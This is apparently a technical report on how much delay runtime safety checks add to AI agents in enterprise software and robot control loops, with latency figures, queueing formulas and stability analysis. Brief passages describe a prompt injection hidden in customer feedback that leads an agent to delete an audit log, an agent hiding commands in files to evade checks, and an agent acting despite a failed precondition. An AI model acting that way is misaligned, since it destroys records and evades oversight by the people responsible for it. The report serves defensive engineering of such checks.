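# Latency of runtime safety checks for AI agents in real-time robotics and enterprise software

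## What is a runtime safety check, and on what timescales do agents and robots act?

A runtime safety check is a test that software applies to an AI agent's action while the agent is operating, usually just before the action takes effect. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses actions, such as querying a company's database, sending an email or moving a robot arm, and other software carries them out. How much the check's delay matters depends on how fast the rest of the system runs. A 10-millisecond check adds a negligible delay when a language model needs several seconds to choose its next step. But the loop that steers a robot's joints commonly runs 1,000 times a second, so the same check would take as long as ten cycles of the loop.

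Language models act through tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and a surrounding program executes the function. A runtime safety check can run between these two steps. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, an open specification for such checks, argues that this is the only reliable place for one, because outside software cannot follow the model's reasoning before the call, and many effects on external systems are irreversible once the function runs.

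A blocking check holds the action until the verdict arrives. The simplest verdicts are allow and block, and Errico adds three more: modify the action, defer it until more information is available, or ask a person. Modifying an action might mean returning fewer rows than the agent requested or moving a robot arm more slowly. The choice between blocking and asking depends on how much the check can tell from the action alone. In *AgentWall* (2026), a checking layer for agents that run on a user's own computer, the default rules block a command that drops a database table but ask a person about a command that deletes rows from one. Deleting rows looks dangerous in isolation, but it is the right action if the user has just asked the agent to clear out test data.

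Security engineers call an organisation's written rules its policy, so the term "policy check" is common in the literature. Roboticists use "policy" to mean the mapping from what a robot observes to the command it issues next, usually a trained neural network. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this second sense, treating a language model that moves an arm as the policy. To avoid confusion, this report uses "rule check" for a test against written rules and "motion model" for a learned model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements.

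### A database query and an arm movement

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, but an instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to write a query that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. The firewall's client library catches the call, suspends the agent, and sends the function name and arguments to a separate checking service. The service extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks, tests the call against the written rules and returns a verdict, with a median delay of 8.3 ms.

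If the verdict is to block, the database never receives the query. If the service requires a human decision, the agent stays suspended while the library checks for a reviewer's answer every two seconds, for up to five minutes. The delay doesn't affect the query, though it may frustrate the user.

An arm movement begins in much the same way. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, describes a robot asked to find a red cup and bring it to the dining table. A language model acts as the planner, splitting the request into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup, then calling a skill for each part. In the systems that Du and colleagues study, the language model also writes the numerical targets itself, such as a position and orientation for the gripper, inside an ordinary structured tool call. A rule check can intercept that call just as it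 would a query, and block it if the target lies outside the permitted workspace.

After a safety check approves a tool call, a database executes one command, but a robot has to turn its target into a path, the path into a stream of joint positions, and each joint position into signals for the motors. During a two-second reach, an arm that accepts 30 new targets a second needs 60 of them. A joint control loop at 1,000 cycles a second runs 2,000 times, and the loops inside the motors run tens of thousands of times or more. A check on the original tool call runs only once, while a check on every joint command runs 2,000 times and must finish each time before the next cycle is due.

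The situation can also change during those two seconds. In the red-cup example, the user interrupts the grasp to say they wanted the blue cup. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the software around the model must then do more than send a cancellation. Before it sends any conflicting command, it must confirm that the motion has stopped and that the robot is holding a suitable position. The design therefore includes an event monitor, which is also a runtime safety check, applied to an action already under way. It tracks the user, the robot's body and its surroundings at a high rate, and can slow or stop the motion under fixed safety rules without waiting for the planner.

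### The layers of a robot and their periods

A robot of this kind has several layers that run at different speeds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* assigns planning to a frontier language model, which takes several seconds to tens of seconds per decision, though smaller models trained for planning can decide about once a second. Motion-control skills run at roughly 5 to 200 cycles a second on some commercial robots, and body control runs at roughly 50 to 1,000.

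Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed current systems on Mind2Act World, a benchmark of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot that they introduced in November in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*. Three language-model agents averaged between 11.0 seconds (GPT-6 Astra) and 35.6 seconds (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) per call. Six end-to-end motion models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements, took between 77.1 and 488.1 ms. These figures compare whole set-ups, because the researchers reached the agents through their providers' online interfaces but ran the motion models locally on a single graphics processor.

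The simulated arms accept a new target every 33 ms, but a motion model takes much longer than that to run. The model therefore produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, and the robot executes several of them before the next call. On a physical robot, a model that needs 488 ms would have to supply about 15 targets in advance to keep the arm moving during the computation. Mind2Act World does not impose this requirement because the simulator pauses during every model call.

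Pausing the clock during model calls makes the agents look more capable than they would be in real time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90% of its attempts at a task that requires pressing a button while it is lit. But its calls on physical execution tasks averaged 9.2 seconds, and the hardest version of the button task allows only 2.6 seconds. If the clock kept running, the light would change long before the model answered. The model is therefore too slow for the real-time version even without a safety check, and a ten-millisecond check would lengthen each call by only about 0.1%.

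The layers beneath the motion model are older and much faster. *Robotic Demands on On-Board Data Processing* (Bahls, Bihler and colleagues, 2019), from the German Aerospace Center, describes three nested loops in a lightweight robot arm. Cartesian control steers the end of the arm through space, joint control regulates the position or torque of each joint, and motor control turns the result into the electrical pulses that drive the motor. The loops have to run fast because the usual control methods treat the robot as changing continuously, an approximation that holds only if measurements are frequent enough.

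| Layer | What it produces | Time per call or cycle | What ten milliseconds amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning by a language model | next sub-task or target | 11.0–35.6 s | 0.03–0.09% of a call |
| Motion model | action chunk | 77–488 ms | 2–13% of a call |
| Cartesian control | motion of the end of the arm | 0.33–2 ms | 5–30 cycles |
| Joint control | position or torque of each joint | 0.1–2 ms | 5–100 cycles |
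| Motor control | electrical pulses for the motor | 0.01–0.05 ms | 200–1,000 cycles |

The first two rows give the times that Huang and colleagues measured, and the other three convert the frequencies that Bahls and colleagues report. Individual robots differ from these figures. For instance, the lower limit of 50 cycles a second in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* applies to a broad category that includes whole-body balance in humanoids. At that rate, a ten-millisecond check would take up half a cycle.

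### Measuring delay

Latency is the time from a request to its result, and throughput is the number of results per second. A system can have high throughput even when every result is slow. For example, a checking service that works on ten commands at once and spends ten milliseconds on each delivers 1,000 verdicts a second, but each verdict still arrives ten milliseconds after its command. That is fast enough for a company with thousands of agents but too slow for a joint control loop that has to wait for each verdict.

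Latency also varies from call to call. Half the calls take less time than the median. Tail latency describes the slowest calls, and engineers often measure it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile, according to MIT's *Recitation 8 — The Tail at Scale*. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 ms and a 99th percentile of 76 ms for 1,000 requests to a checking service built by Uchibeke's own company. One slow call in a hundred is a minor nuisance for an agent that makes a tool call every few seconds, but a system that runs a check in each of 1,000 cycles a second would get ten late answers every second.

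Jitter is the variation in timing from one cycle to the next. A real-time loop has to update periodically and can tolerate only a small margin of error, according to *Understanding real-time programming* in the documentation for ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. Worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. Measurements alone cannot establish this bound. The slowest rule check in the tests of *AgentWall* took 0.745 ms, but another check might take longer. Uchibeke restricts the rules to simple comparisons and membership tests, so that the number of steps grows only with the number of rules, typically three to eight. This limits the number of evaluation steps, but not the delay that a busy processor or network may add.

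ROS 2's *Introduction to Real-time Systems* classifies deadlines by what happens when they are missed. A deadline is hard if missing it counts as a failure of the system, as in an aircraft's autopilot, and soft if the system merely works less well, as when a video stutters. A firm deadline lies between them: the system discards a late result and carries on. In this classification, a deadline can be hard or soft whether it is a few milliseconds or several seconds long.

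### The time available for a check

A rule check that runs as a separate service and exchanges messages with the agent typically takes on the order of ten milliseconds, but other checks can be much faster or slower. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a firewall that looks up a fixed table in microseconds with checks that weigh the scope of the task and the origin of the arguments, which may need tens to hundreds of milliseconds. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds its checks into the core of an operating system, reports a similar range within one design. Its rule-based layers take 11.3 microseconds in total, but the full check takes about 358 ms when a model also evaluates what the call means.

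Latency also depends on where the check runs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a rule check of realistic size takes less than a millisecond when it runs beside the agent, and the 0.198 ms average in *AgentWall* is consistent with this estimate. But a local check can still be slow. When Uchibeke ran the evaluation locally, with no network, the median rose from 53 to 174 ms because of the overhead of launching a separate Python process.

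Whether a given check fits into a robot's control loop is a matter of addition. In every cycle, as Bahls and colleagues set out, the robot must deliver a complete set of sensor readings to the control unit, compute new commands, and deliver those to the motors. A blocking check inside the loop adds a fourth item, and all four must fit within the control period, the time allowed for one cycle:

**sensing + computing + checking + sending ≤ control period**

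A loop that runs at 1,000 cycles a second has a period of 1 ms. If it spends 0.2 ms on sensing, 0.3 ms on computing and 0.2 ms on sending, 0.3 ms remains for the safety check. The average rule check in *AgentWall* would fit, but its slowest would not, and a 10 ms check would take ten full periods. If the deadline is hard, all of these times have to be worst-case figures. The designer also has to reserve part of the 0.3 ms for jitter, which Bahls and colleagues point out is greater when data pass from the robot's internal network to an ordinary processor.

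## Why can file and database agents afford ten milliseconds per check?

An agent that works on files and databases has no control period to meet. In each cycle, it proposes an action, waits for the result and calls the model to choose the next step. The model call usually takes far longer than the rest of the cycle, so a ten-millisecond check makes the cycle only slightly longer.

The firewall AEGIS, from the database example in the previous section, is typical of checks that take about this long. Its client library and checking service communicate over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The service extracts text from each call's arguments down to 32 levels of nesting, because an attacker could otherwise hide a command in a list within a list. It flags the call as suspicious if the arguments are nested more deeply than that or contain more than 10,000 pieces of text.

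The 22 attack patterns cover seven categories, including SQL injection (inserting unauthorised commands into a database query), access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data. The scan gives more weight to the content of the arguments than to the tool's name, so a destructive function can't get through just by having a harmless name. To check calls against the organisation's written rules, the service converts each rule into executable form once and keeps the result in memory, so it doesn't have to repeat the conversion on every call.

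Based on these tests, the service allows calls of low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a rule and holds high-risk ones for a person to review. It also signs a record of each decision and adds it to a log. Each log entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so an auditor can detect whether anyone has later altered an entry.

Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive calls with the service running locally. The median was 8.3 ms, the 95th percentile 14.7 ms and the 99th percentile 23.1 ms. Their chart's legend gives slightly different values (8.1, 16.1 and 20.8 ms), which they do not explain. The timing covers text extraction, the HTTP exchange, the pattern scan and the rules. They do not list signing the log entry among the timed steps, so the full check may take somewhat longer.

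AEGIS puts a typical model call at 1 to 30 seconds. The median check adds 0.8% to a one-second call and 0.03% to a 30-second call. A check at the 99th percentile adds 2.3% to a one-second call. AEGIS also limits each agent to 100 tool calls a minute, and checking all 100 at the median speed would take 0.83 seconds. A joint control loop running 1,000 times a second would reach that limit in a tenth of a second.

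### Where the time goes

Yuan and colleagues do not break the 8.3 ms down by stage, but measurements of other systems suggest that evaluating the rules takes only a small part of it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of checks, also sits between an agent and its tools. At its release in April, Microsoft (2026) reported a 99th percentile latency below 0.1 ms for the rule engine. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* lists a 99th percentile of 0.416 ms for the full set of checks, which includes an audit log. The median is 0.0086 ms for the rules alone and 0.069 ms for the full set. Logging accounts for about 0.05 ms of that, roughly six times as long as evaluating the rules.

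More elaborate rules take longer to check. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule names a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule requires it to ask the user if the recipient is not a family member. Evaluating the conditions took an average of 2.83 ms for agents that write and run code, whose tasks averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 ms for agents that plan household tasks for a robot, whose tasks averaged 9.82 seconds. The robot checks apply to whole steps such as "pour", not to joint commands.

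Acting on a triggered rule can take much longer than evaluating it. Stopping the agent is almost immediate, but asking the user takes as long as the user needs to answer, and having the language model re-examine its plan takes as long as another model call.

Writing records to disk adds more time. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a system that enforces the order of steps when people and agents develop software together. An agent can't start a step until the system has issued a single-use token showing that the required reviews are complete. Evaluating the rules, issuing a token and verifying a token each take less than 50 microseconds. Adding an entry to the audit log takes 127 microseconds, and saving a checkpoint so that work can resume after an interruption takes 672 microseconds.

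The whole path through these controls adds 33.3 ms to a task, or 1.1% of a three-second model call. Prifti and colleagues replaced every model with a stand-in in this test, so the figure excludes any time for language-model reviews. They attribute most of the 33.3 ms to disk writes. But one log entry and one checkpoint together take only 0.8 ms, so the path must either perform dozens of writes or include other delays that they do not itemise.

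The time needed to send messages between programs varies even more. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC*, a benchmark from a small open-source project, reports about 0.08 ms for a request to a separate checking service when a single client reuses an open connection. The networked service that Uchibeke timed had a median of 53 ms. A check by a separate service can therefore take less than a millisecond, though it can easily take several if the request has to cross a network or pass through slower software.

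Engineers who want to shorten a ten-millisecond check should therefore look first at the connection and the log. Running the rules inside the agent's own process removes the need to send a message. Writing the log entry after returning the verdict means the agent doesn't have to wait for the disk, but a crash before the entry is written could leave an action with no record.

### How the delay adds up over a task

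Suppose an agent takes 500 actions to complete a task, and the model needs three seconds to choose each one. The model calls take 25 minutes in total. A ten-millisecond check on every action adds five seconds, or 0.33%.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a framework for building legal and company rules into agents, turns this kind of arithmetic into a design rule. The time for one step of an agent is a sum:

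**step = model call + check before the action + tool call + monitoring during it + check afterwards**

Besanson's rule is that a check's latency should be at most the same order of magnitude as the tool call's, and always less than the model call's. Tool calls take from a fraction of a second to several seconds, so ten milliseconds is usually well within the limit. The rule excludes checks that use a second language model to judge whether an action is acceptable. Such a check can double the waiting time, and its result may vary between calls, which is the unpredictability the check is supposed to contain. When a safety rule requires interpreting language, Besanson recommends training a small, deterministic classifier in advance.

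Fast checks on single actions miss violations that only become visible across several actions. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit, as of April, does not connect a sequence of individually permitted calls that together do harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, found a related problem with an agent given instructions for operating Databricks, a data platform. The instructions told the agent to stop if its command-line program was out of date. In one run, the version check did not return the required result, but the agent issued commands anyway. Each command was permissible on its own, but issuing them without a successful version check violated the instructions.

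VIGIL checks the proposed action together with the record of the agent's past actions. A language model first translates the written instructions into formal rules. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then tests whether the record is consistent with those rules. On 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation, VIGIL caught 69 violations, while AgentSpec, which examined one action at a time, caught 34.

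The full process took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, of which the translation took 4.05 seconds and the solver 0.27. Li and colleagues call the overhead "effectively free" because an ordinary command issued by a coding agent takes four to six seconds. The solver alone adds little to that time, but the full process takes about as long as the command. Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules for reuse, so that most checks would need only the solver.

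Applied to every action in the 500-action task, the checks described so far would add these amounts to the 25 minutes of model calls:

| Check on every action | Time per check | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit, rules only (median) | 0.0086 ms | 0.004 s |
| AgentSpec, conditions for a code agent (average) | 2.83 ms | 1.4 s |
| AEGIS (median) | 8.3 ms | 4.2 s |
| AEGIS, if every call took as long as the 99th percentile | 23.1 ms | 11.6 s |
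| Full path of Prifti and colleagues | 33.3 ms | 16.7 s |
| VIGIL, solver only (average) | 270 ms | 2 min 15 s |
| VIGIL, with a new translation every time | 4,380 ms | 36 min 30 s |

A check could take 30 milliseconds and still add only about 1% to the task's duration. But repeating VIGIL's translation before every action would take longer than the agent's own model calls.

### Why waiting is usually harmless

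The delay is also tolerable because little happens while the agent waits. An agent that AEGIS has suspended runs no tools and makes no further model calls. Files and database records stay the same unless someone else changes them. An instruction to correct a customer's address, for example, works just as well ten milliseconds later.

Refusing the action is also usually safe because, as Li and colleagues point out, a blocked call has no effects to undo. The operator can end the run, ask the user for approval, or return the agent's workspace to its last checkpoint and let the agent plan again.

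Databases can also group several changes into a transaction, then either commit them all or roll them all back. This lets a check inspect the changes before they become permanent. It works well for a check that takes milliseconds, but an open transaction may lock records that other users need. A check that depends on a person's decision is better completed before the transaction begins.

Emails and payments are harder to reverse, but holding one back for ten milliseconds rarely does any harm. For decisions that need a person, Besanson proposes comparing the wait with the action's reversibility window, the time within which someone could still undo it without mounting costs. If no reviewer can answer within that window, the system should refuse the action. In Besanson's example, the system holds an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more for up to 600 seconds, then rejects it if no reviewer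 has answered. The company may lose time but commits no money. The same default can be dangerous for a robot, which may be carrying a load or in the middle of a step when the action is refused.

### Data that change between the check and the action

A check's verdict is only useful if the facts behind it still hold when the action runs. This is a minor concern for the pattern scan in AEGIS, because the text of a suspended call does not change. But a check may also depend on facts outside the call, such as a file's owner, an account's balance or a ticket's price, and these can change after the check reads them.

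Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may read a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one, so the program opens the protected file instead.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In one test, the user told the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The page showed $500 when the agent looked and $700 by the time it clicked. In other tests, the buttons moved or a one-time password expired. All ten agents failed in at least one of the three categories: layout changes, data changes, and expiring steps.

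How an agent clicks affects which of these failures it is prone to. An agent that clicks at a position on the screen may hit an advertisement that has just appeared there, while one that finds a button by its identity in the page's code will usually hit the right button or fail outright. The second agent can still click "buy" after the price has changed.

A web page can change between the moment an agent reads it and the moment it clicks. Most of that gap is the several seconds the model spends planning, so a ten-millisecond check lengthens it very little. A check just before the click can even make the agent safer. Jiang and colleagues built one that records changes to the page while the model plans and cancels the click if any of them could matter. This shortens the time in which a change could go undetected from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds.

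With files and databases, software can often remove the risk that a change between the safety check and the action makes the check invalid, however long the check takes. A program can open a file first and then check the file it has opened, so renaming it later makes no difference. A database can test a condition and make a change in a single operation, for example by reducing the stock of an item by one only if at least one remains.

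### Bulk operations and queues

The percentages so far assume that a slow model call comes before every action. But an agent can write a script with one model call, and that script might open 100,000 files. A safety check that runs only on tool calls takes ten milliseconds in total but does not cover what the script does once it starts. Running the same check every time the script opens a file adds 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes.

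*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this choice by placing the rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file or start a program. A rule there can stop a script from committing new code until the tests have passed, even if the agent hid the commit command inside another file. In a comparison that included such hidden commands, ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations, while three checkers that examined only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%.

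Because these checks run so often, they have to be much faster. With 32 rules active, the median time to open a file rose from 0.58 to 6.92 microseconds. That twelvefold increase would add only about 0.6 seconds to the script that opens 100,000 files. Starting a program took 315 microseconds instead of 248.

Zheng and colleagues also measured complete workloads. The same 32 rules added 1.9% to the running time of a replay of 68 agent actions, which included pauses for the model. They added 6.5% to the compilation of the Linux kernel, which starts many programs and reads many files without such pauses. With 100 rules, the overhead was as high as 8.4%. Checks that take microseconds can therefore still slow bulk work noticeably.

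A checking service that many agents share can also develop a queue. If it handles one call at a time and each takes an average of ten milliseconds, it cannot process more than 100 calls a second, and delays build up well before that point. Besanson gives a standard formula for the average wait for a human reviewer, and it applies to a checking service as well:

**average wait = probability of having to wait ÷ (c × μ − λ)**

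Here, c is the number of reviewers or servers, μ is the number of requests each can handle per unit of time, and λ is the number that arrive in that time. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that handling time varies. With a single server, the probability of having to wait is λ ÷ μ. If a check takes an average of 10 ms, the server can handle 100 calls a second. At 50 calls a second, the average wait is 0.5 ÷ (100 − 50) seconds, or 10 ms. At 90 calls a second, it is 90 ms, which brings the average time from request to verdict to 100 ms. At 99 calls a second, the wait alone averages almost a second.

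Human reviewers reach this point much sooner. A reviewer who averages two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. If 27 arrive each hour, the average wait is 18 minutes, well past the ten-minute limit in the purchase-order example.

A service with plenty of spare capacity has much smaller delays, but its slowest responses are still much slower than the rest. AI Agent Assembly sent its service 1,000 requests a second for a minute. The median was 0.144 ms and the 99th percentile was 0.803 ms. The slowest of the 60,000 took 10.89 ms, a delay that would hardly affect a coding agent.

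### Agents that control a telephone network

Some software agents control systems that keep changing while the agents wait. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, set up a test mobile network with simulated radio links and two agents that adjusted its capacity. One agent increased a customer group's share whenever that group's data took too long to arrive. The other reduced the total capacity whenever some of it was idle, to save energy. The agents repeatedly undid each other's changes because each acted on measurements that did not yet reflect the latest ones.

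Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then added a rule check between the agents and the network. It approves a change only if the resulting shares fit within the total capacity, the change is large enough to matter, and neither agent has altered the same setting in the past eight seconds. The check takes negligible time, but delivering an approved change to the base station took a median of 264.7 ms over 750 measurements, because the prototype wrote the new settings to a file that the base station reloaded periodically. A production network would use a different connection, which might be faster or slower.

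The agents made decisions every five seconds, and collecting measurements took about another second. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimated the whole loop's delay at about seven seconds, so they chose the eight-second pause to let each agent see the effect of the last change before making another. With the check, the average swing in total capacity, measured after the first 40 seconds, fell from 8.4 to 0.4 units out of 51 available.

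Ten milliseconds would add only about 0.14% to a seven-second loop. A longer delay, unlike one in a database query, would make the agents act on older measurements. They could push a setting further in the wrong direction before correcting it, so they would need to wait longer between changes to keep the network stable.

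## What does a ten-millisecond delay do to a robot's control loop?

Software that steers a Franka Research 3, a seven-jointed arm used in research, has one millisecond to answer each message from the robot. The arm reports its state 1,000 times a second, and a program on an ordinary computer replies each time with a new command. Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements* sets the deadline as a sum:

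**network round trip + user's computation + robot's processing < 1 ms**

A blocking check in the user's program counts towards the second term. If the total exceeds 1 ms, the arm discards the command. It then reuses the last torques it received or, if the program was sending positions or velocities, extrapolates the motion at constant acceleration. After more than 20 lost commands in a row, the arm stops.

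The user's program gets only part of the millisecond. In a sample network test from Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting*, the round trip took 0.24 ms on average and 0.50 ms at worst. Franka Robotics estimates that less than about 0.3 ms remains for the user's control loop, depending on the computer and its network card. An average rule check in *AgentWall* would take about two-thirds of that, leaving little time to compute the command.

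Franka Robotics also tells programmers never to pause inside the loop, and gives a 0.1 ms pause as its example of what to avoid. A ten-millisecond check would pause the loop 100 times as long.

Other manufacturers set similar limits. Flexiv's *System Requirements* calls for a network round trip under 1 ms for real-time control. Current Universal Robots arms run their control loop 500 times a second, according to the company's *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide*. On Doosan Robotics arms, according to *Real-time Services*, the user can choose a communication period between 1 ms and 1 second and set how many consecutive commands may go missing. A ten-millisecond check could therefore meet the deadline on a Doosan arm if the period were long enough, but the arm would receive fewer commands each second.

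### What AEGIS's delays would do to the arm

*AEGIS*, the tool-call firewall described earlier, had a median delay of 8.3 ms. It wasn't designed for joint control loops, but the Franka rule lets us calculate how its delays would affect one.

If the program waited for a check in every cycle, every command would miss its deadline. The arm would stop after about 20 ms, and the service would have returned only two verdicts by then.

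A single check in an otherwise fast loop is less disruptive. The arm misses about eight commands at the median latency of 8.3 ms and about 15 at the 95th percentile of 14.7 ms, and it continues in both cases. At the 99th percentile of 23.1 ms, it misses about 23 and stops. An arm that ran one such check every second would therefore stop at least once every 100 seconds on average.

Short interruptions also happen without a safety check. Facebook Research's *Troubleshooting*, part of the documentation for its robot control software Polymetis, gives sample timings for two controllers connected to a simulated Franka arm. The controllers averaged 0.22 and 0.31 ms per cycle, but their slowest cycles took 4.1 and 5.9 ms. A real arm would miss several commands during each of those slow cycles but would not stop.

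The arm can still stop when commands resume. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* limits the change in torque on each joint to 1,000 newton-metres per second, or 1 newton-metre per cycle. The torque stays fixed during an eight-cycle gap, when a running controller could have changed it by up to 8 newton-metres. If the first command after the gap changes the torque by more than 1 newton-metre, it breaks the limit and the arm aborts the motion.

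Position commands are even more sensitive. Suppose a joint is speeding up at half its permitted acceleration and should level off to a constant speed just as the check begins. After eight cycles of extrapolation, it is about a hundredth of a degree ahead of the plan. A command that returns it to the planned position within one cycle requires an acceleration roughly 20 times the limit.

Franka's programming library reduces this risk by limiting how fast commands can change, which spreads the correction over several cycles. But Franka Robotics warns that filtering or limiting a signal that isn't smooth can itself make the motion unstable.

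A designer could avoid the missed deadlines by overlapping the checks, with ten in progress at a time, so that the arm receives a command every cycle. But this would create a different problem, because each command would respond to the arm's position ten milliseconds earlier.

### Why late corrections cause oscillation

A feedback controller measures how far a joint is from its target and pushes the joint to reduce that distance. If the joint is swinging back and forth around the target, the controller has to push against the swing. When the push comes late, part of it acts after the joint has reversed direction, and that part makes the swing larger.

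How much this matters depends on how fast the joint is swinging. Engineers express the delay as an angle called phase lag, in which 360° is one complete oscillation:

**phase lag in degrees = 360 × frequency × delay**

A pure delay doesn't weaken a signal at any frequency (Frazzoli, 2010, *Recitation 11*, MIT lecture notes), so the robot's corrections are as strong as before but arrive late. At 20 hertz (Hz), or 20 oscillations per second, one oscillation takes 50 ms, so a ten-millisecond delay is a fifth of it, or 72°. At 1 Hz, the same delay is only 3.6°.

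Whether the lag makes the loop unstable depends on the loop's crossover frequency and phase margin. A typical loop corrects slow errors strongly and fast ones weakly. The crossover frequency is the point in between, where an oscillation returns from one pass around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at that frequency before the returning correction reinforces the oscillation instead of opposing it, so that the oscillation no longer dies out.

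Dividing the margin by the lag that each second of delay adds gives the longest delay the loop can tolerate, which *Delay and delay margin*, from an online course in control engineering, calls the delay margin:

**delay margin = phase margin ÷ (360 × crossover frequency)**

A loop with a phase margin of 60° and a crossover frequency of 20 Hz has a delay margin of 60 ÷ 7,200 seconds, or 8.3 ms. A ten-millisecond delay exceeds this and reduces the phase margin to −12°, so the joint would swing more and more widely until it reached a physical limit or the robot shut down. With a crossover at 1 Hz, the same delay would only reduce the phase margin from 60° to 56.4°, which makes little difference.

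A safety check can harm a robot's performance long before its delay makes the control loop unstable, so a usable loop has to stay well clear of that limit. Engineers typically recommend a phase margin of at least 30° to 45°, according to *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control* (Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2004). The 20 Hz loop's phase margin falls to 45° after an extra delay of 2.1 ms and to 30° after 4.2 ms.

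The number of cycles a delay lasts is a poor guide to its effect on stability. Cervin, Henriksson and colleagues (2003), in *How Does Control Timing Affect Performance?*, calculated how delay affects an electric motor whose controller reads its position at regular intervals. A delay of one full cycle made almost no difference when the controller took a reading every millisecond, but it made the motor unstable when the readings were ten milliseconds apart. Part of the difference comes from the slower readings themselves, because each command stays in effect longer.

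### Constant delay and jitter

A designer can allow for a check that always takes the same time. Frazzoli gives two ways to restore a phase margin that is too small. One is to add phase lead, which makes the controller respond more to how fast the error is changing, so it acts earlier in each swing. The other is to lower the crossover frequency, usually by making the controller respond less strongly to the error.

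Lowering the crossover makes the robot slower to correct errors. Suppose the 20 Hz loop has to keep a margin of 45° with a ten-millisecond check, and the redesigned loop would still have a 60° margin without the delay. The delay can reduce the margin by only 15°, which requires a crossover of about 4.2 Hz. The robot would remain stable but take almost five times as long to correct a disturbance.

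For the motor in the 2003 study, Cervin and colleagues adjusted the controller for a delay of 7.5 ms by reducing the strength of its response to a position error from 1.5 to 0.78, and its response to changes in the error by a little under a quarter. They also tested a controller that measured part of the delay in every cycle and adjusted to it. As the maximum delay grew, this controller's performance deteriorated much more slowly than that of a controller with fixed settings.

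A controller can compensate for only so much delay, particularly in a machine that falls over without constant correction, such as a humanoid balancing on its feet. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) showed that such systems can have a maximum delay beyond which no standard linear controller can keep them stable. Above that maximum, the only remedies are a shorter delay or a different kind of controller.

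Jitter is harder to allow for, because the designer doesn't know how late any particular command will be. A 2004 study by Cervin and colleagues compared constant and varying delays for two controllers of the same motor, both with a ten-millisecond control period. A standard controller designed without regard to delay remained stable with a constant delay of up to 7.8 ms. If the delay could change from cycle to cycle, stability was guaranteed only up to 3.7 ms. A controller designed for a 5 ms delay tolerated a constant delay of up to 15.5 ms, but at most 7.1 ms of variation.

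A constant delay of 8.3 ms, AEGIS's median, would be too long for the standard controller, but the controller designed for delay could handle it. However, AEGIS's 99th percentile is 14.8 ms above its median, about twice the largest variation that the controller designed for delay is guaranteed to tolerate. The motor might still remain stable, because the guarantee covers even the worst pattern of delays, and most patterns are less harmful. But the designer of a safety-critical robot needs the guarantee.

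Much of this variation comes from sharing a network or processor. In one simulation, Cervin and colleagues sent the motor's measurements and commands over a network, with an ideal round trip of 3.5 ms. They then filled half the network's capacity with other traffic and gave the controller's processor a more urgent task that took 3 ms out of every 7. The resulting delays led to poor control. A checking service that shares a robot's computer with camera processing or a motion model could be delayed in the same way.

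A designer can turn jitter into a constant delay by holding every approved command until a fixed time after the measurement, but every command then waits as long as the slowest one. Covering 99% of AEGIS's calls would take a delay of 23.1 ms, more than the 15.5 ms that even the controller designed for delay can tolerate, and one command in a hundred would still arrive late. For a check inside a feedback loop, reducing the slowest times can therefore matter more than reducing the median.

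### Where ten milliseconds fits

Higher layers of a robot have longer control periods and usually lower crossover frequencies, so both problems are smaller there. The table shows how much of the control period a ten-millisecond check would take at five control rates.

| Layer | Cycles a second | Control period | Share taken by 10 ms | Does a blocking check fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control on a Franka arm | 1,000 | 1 ms | 1,000% | No |
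| Control loop of a Universal Robots arm | 500 | 2 ms | 500% | No |
| Fast motion model or position commands to an industrial arm | 167 | 6 ms | 167% | No |
| Slower motion commands, such as joint velocities | 50 | 20 ms | 50% | Only if all other work reliably takes less than 10 ms |
| Motion model sending joint targets | 10 | 100 ms | 10% | Usually |

Only much shorter checks are possible in the two fastest rows. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, describes a controller that compares each joint's position, speed and torque with fixed limits in every one-millisecond cycle.

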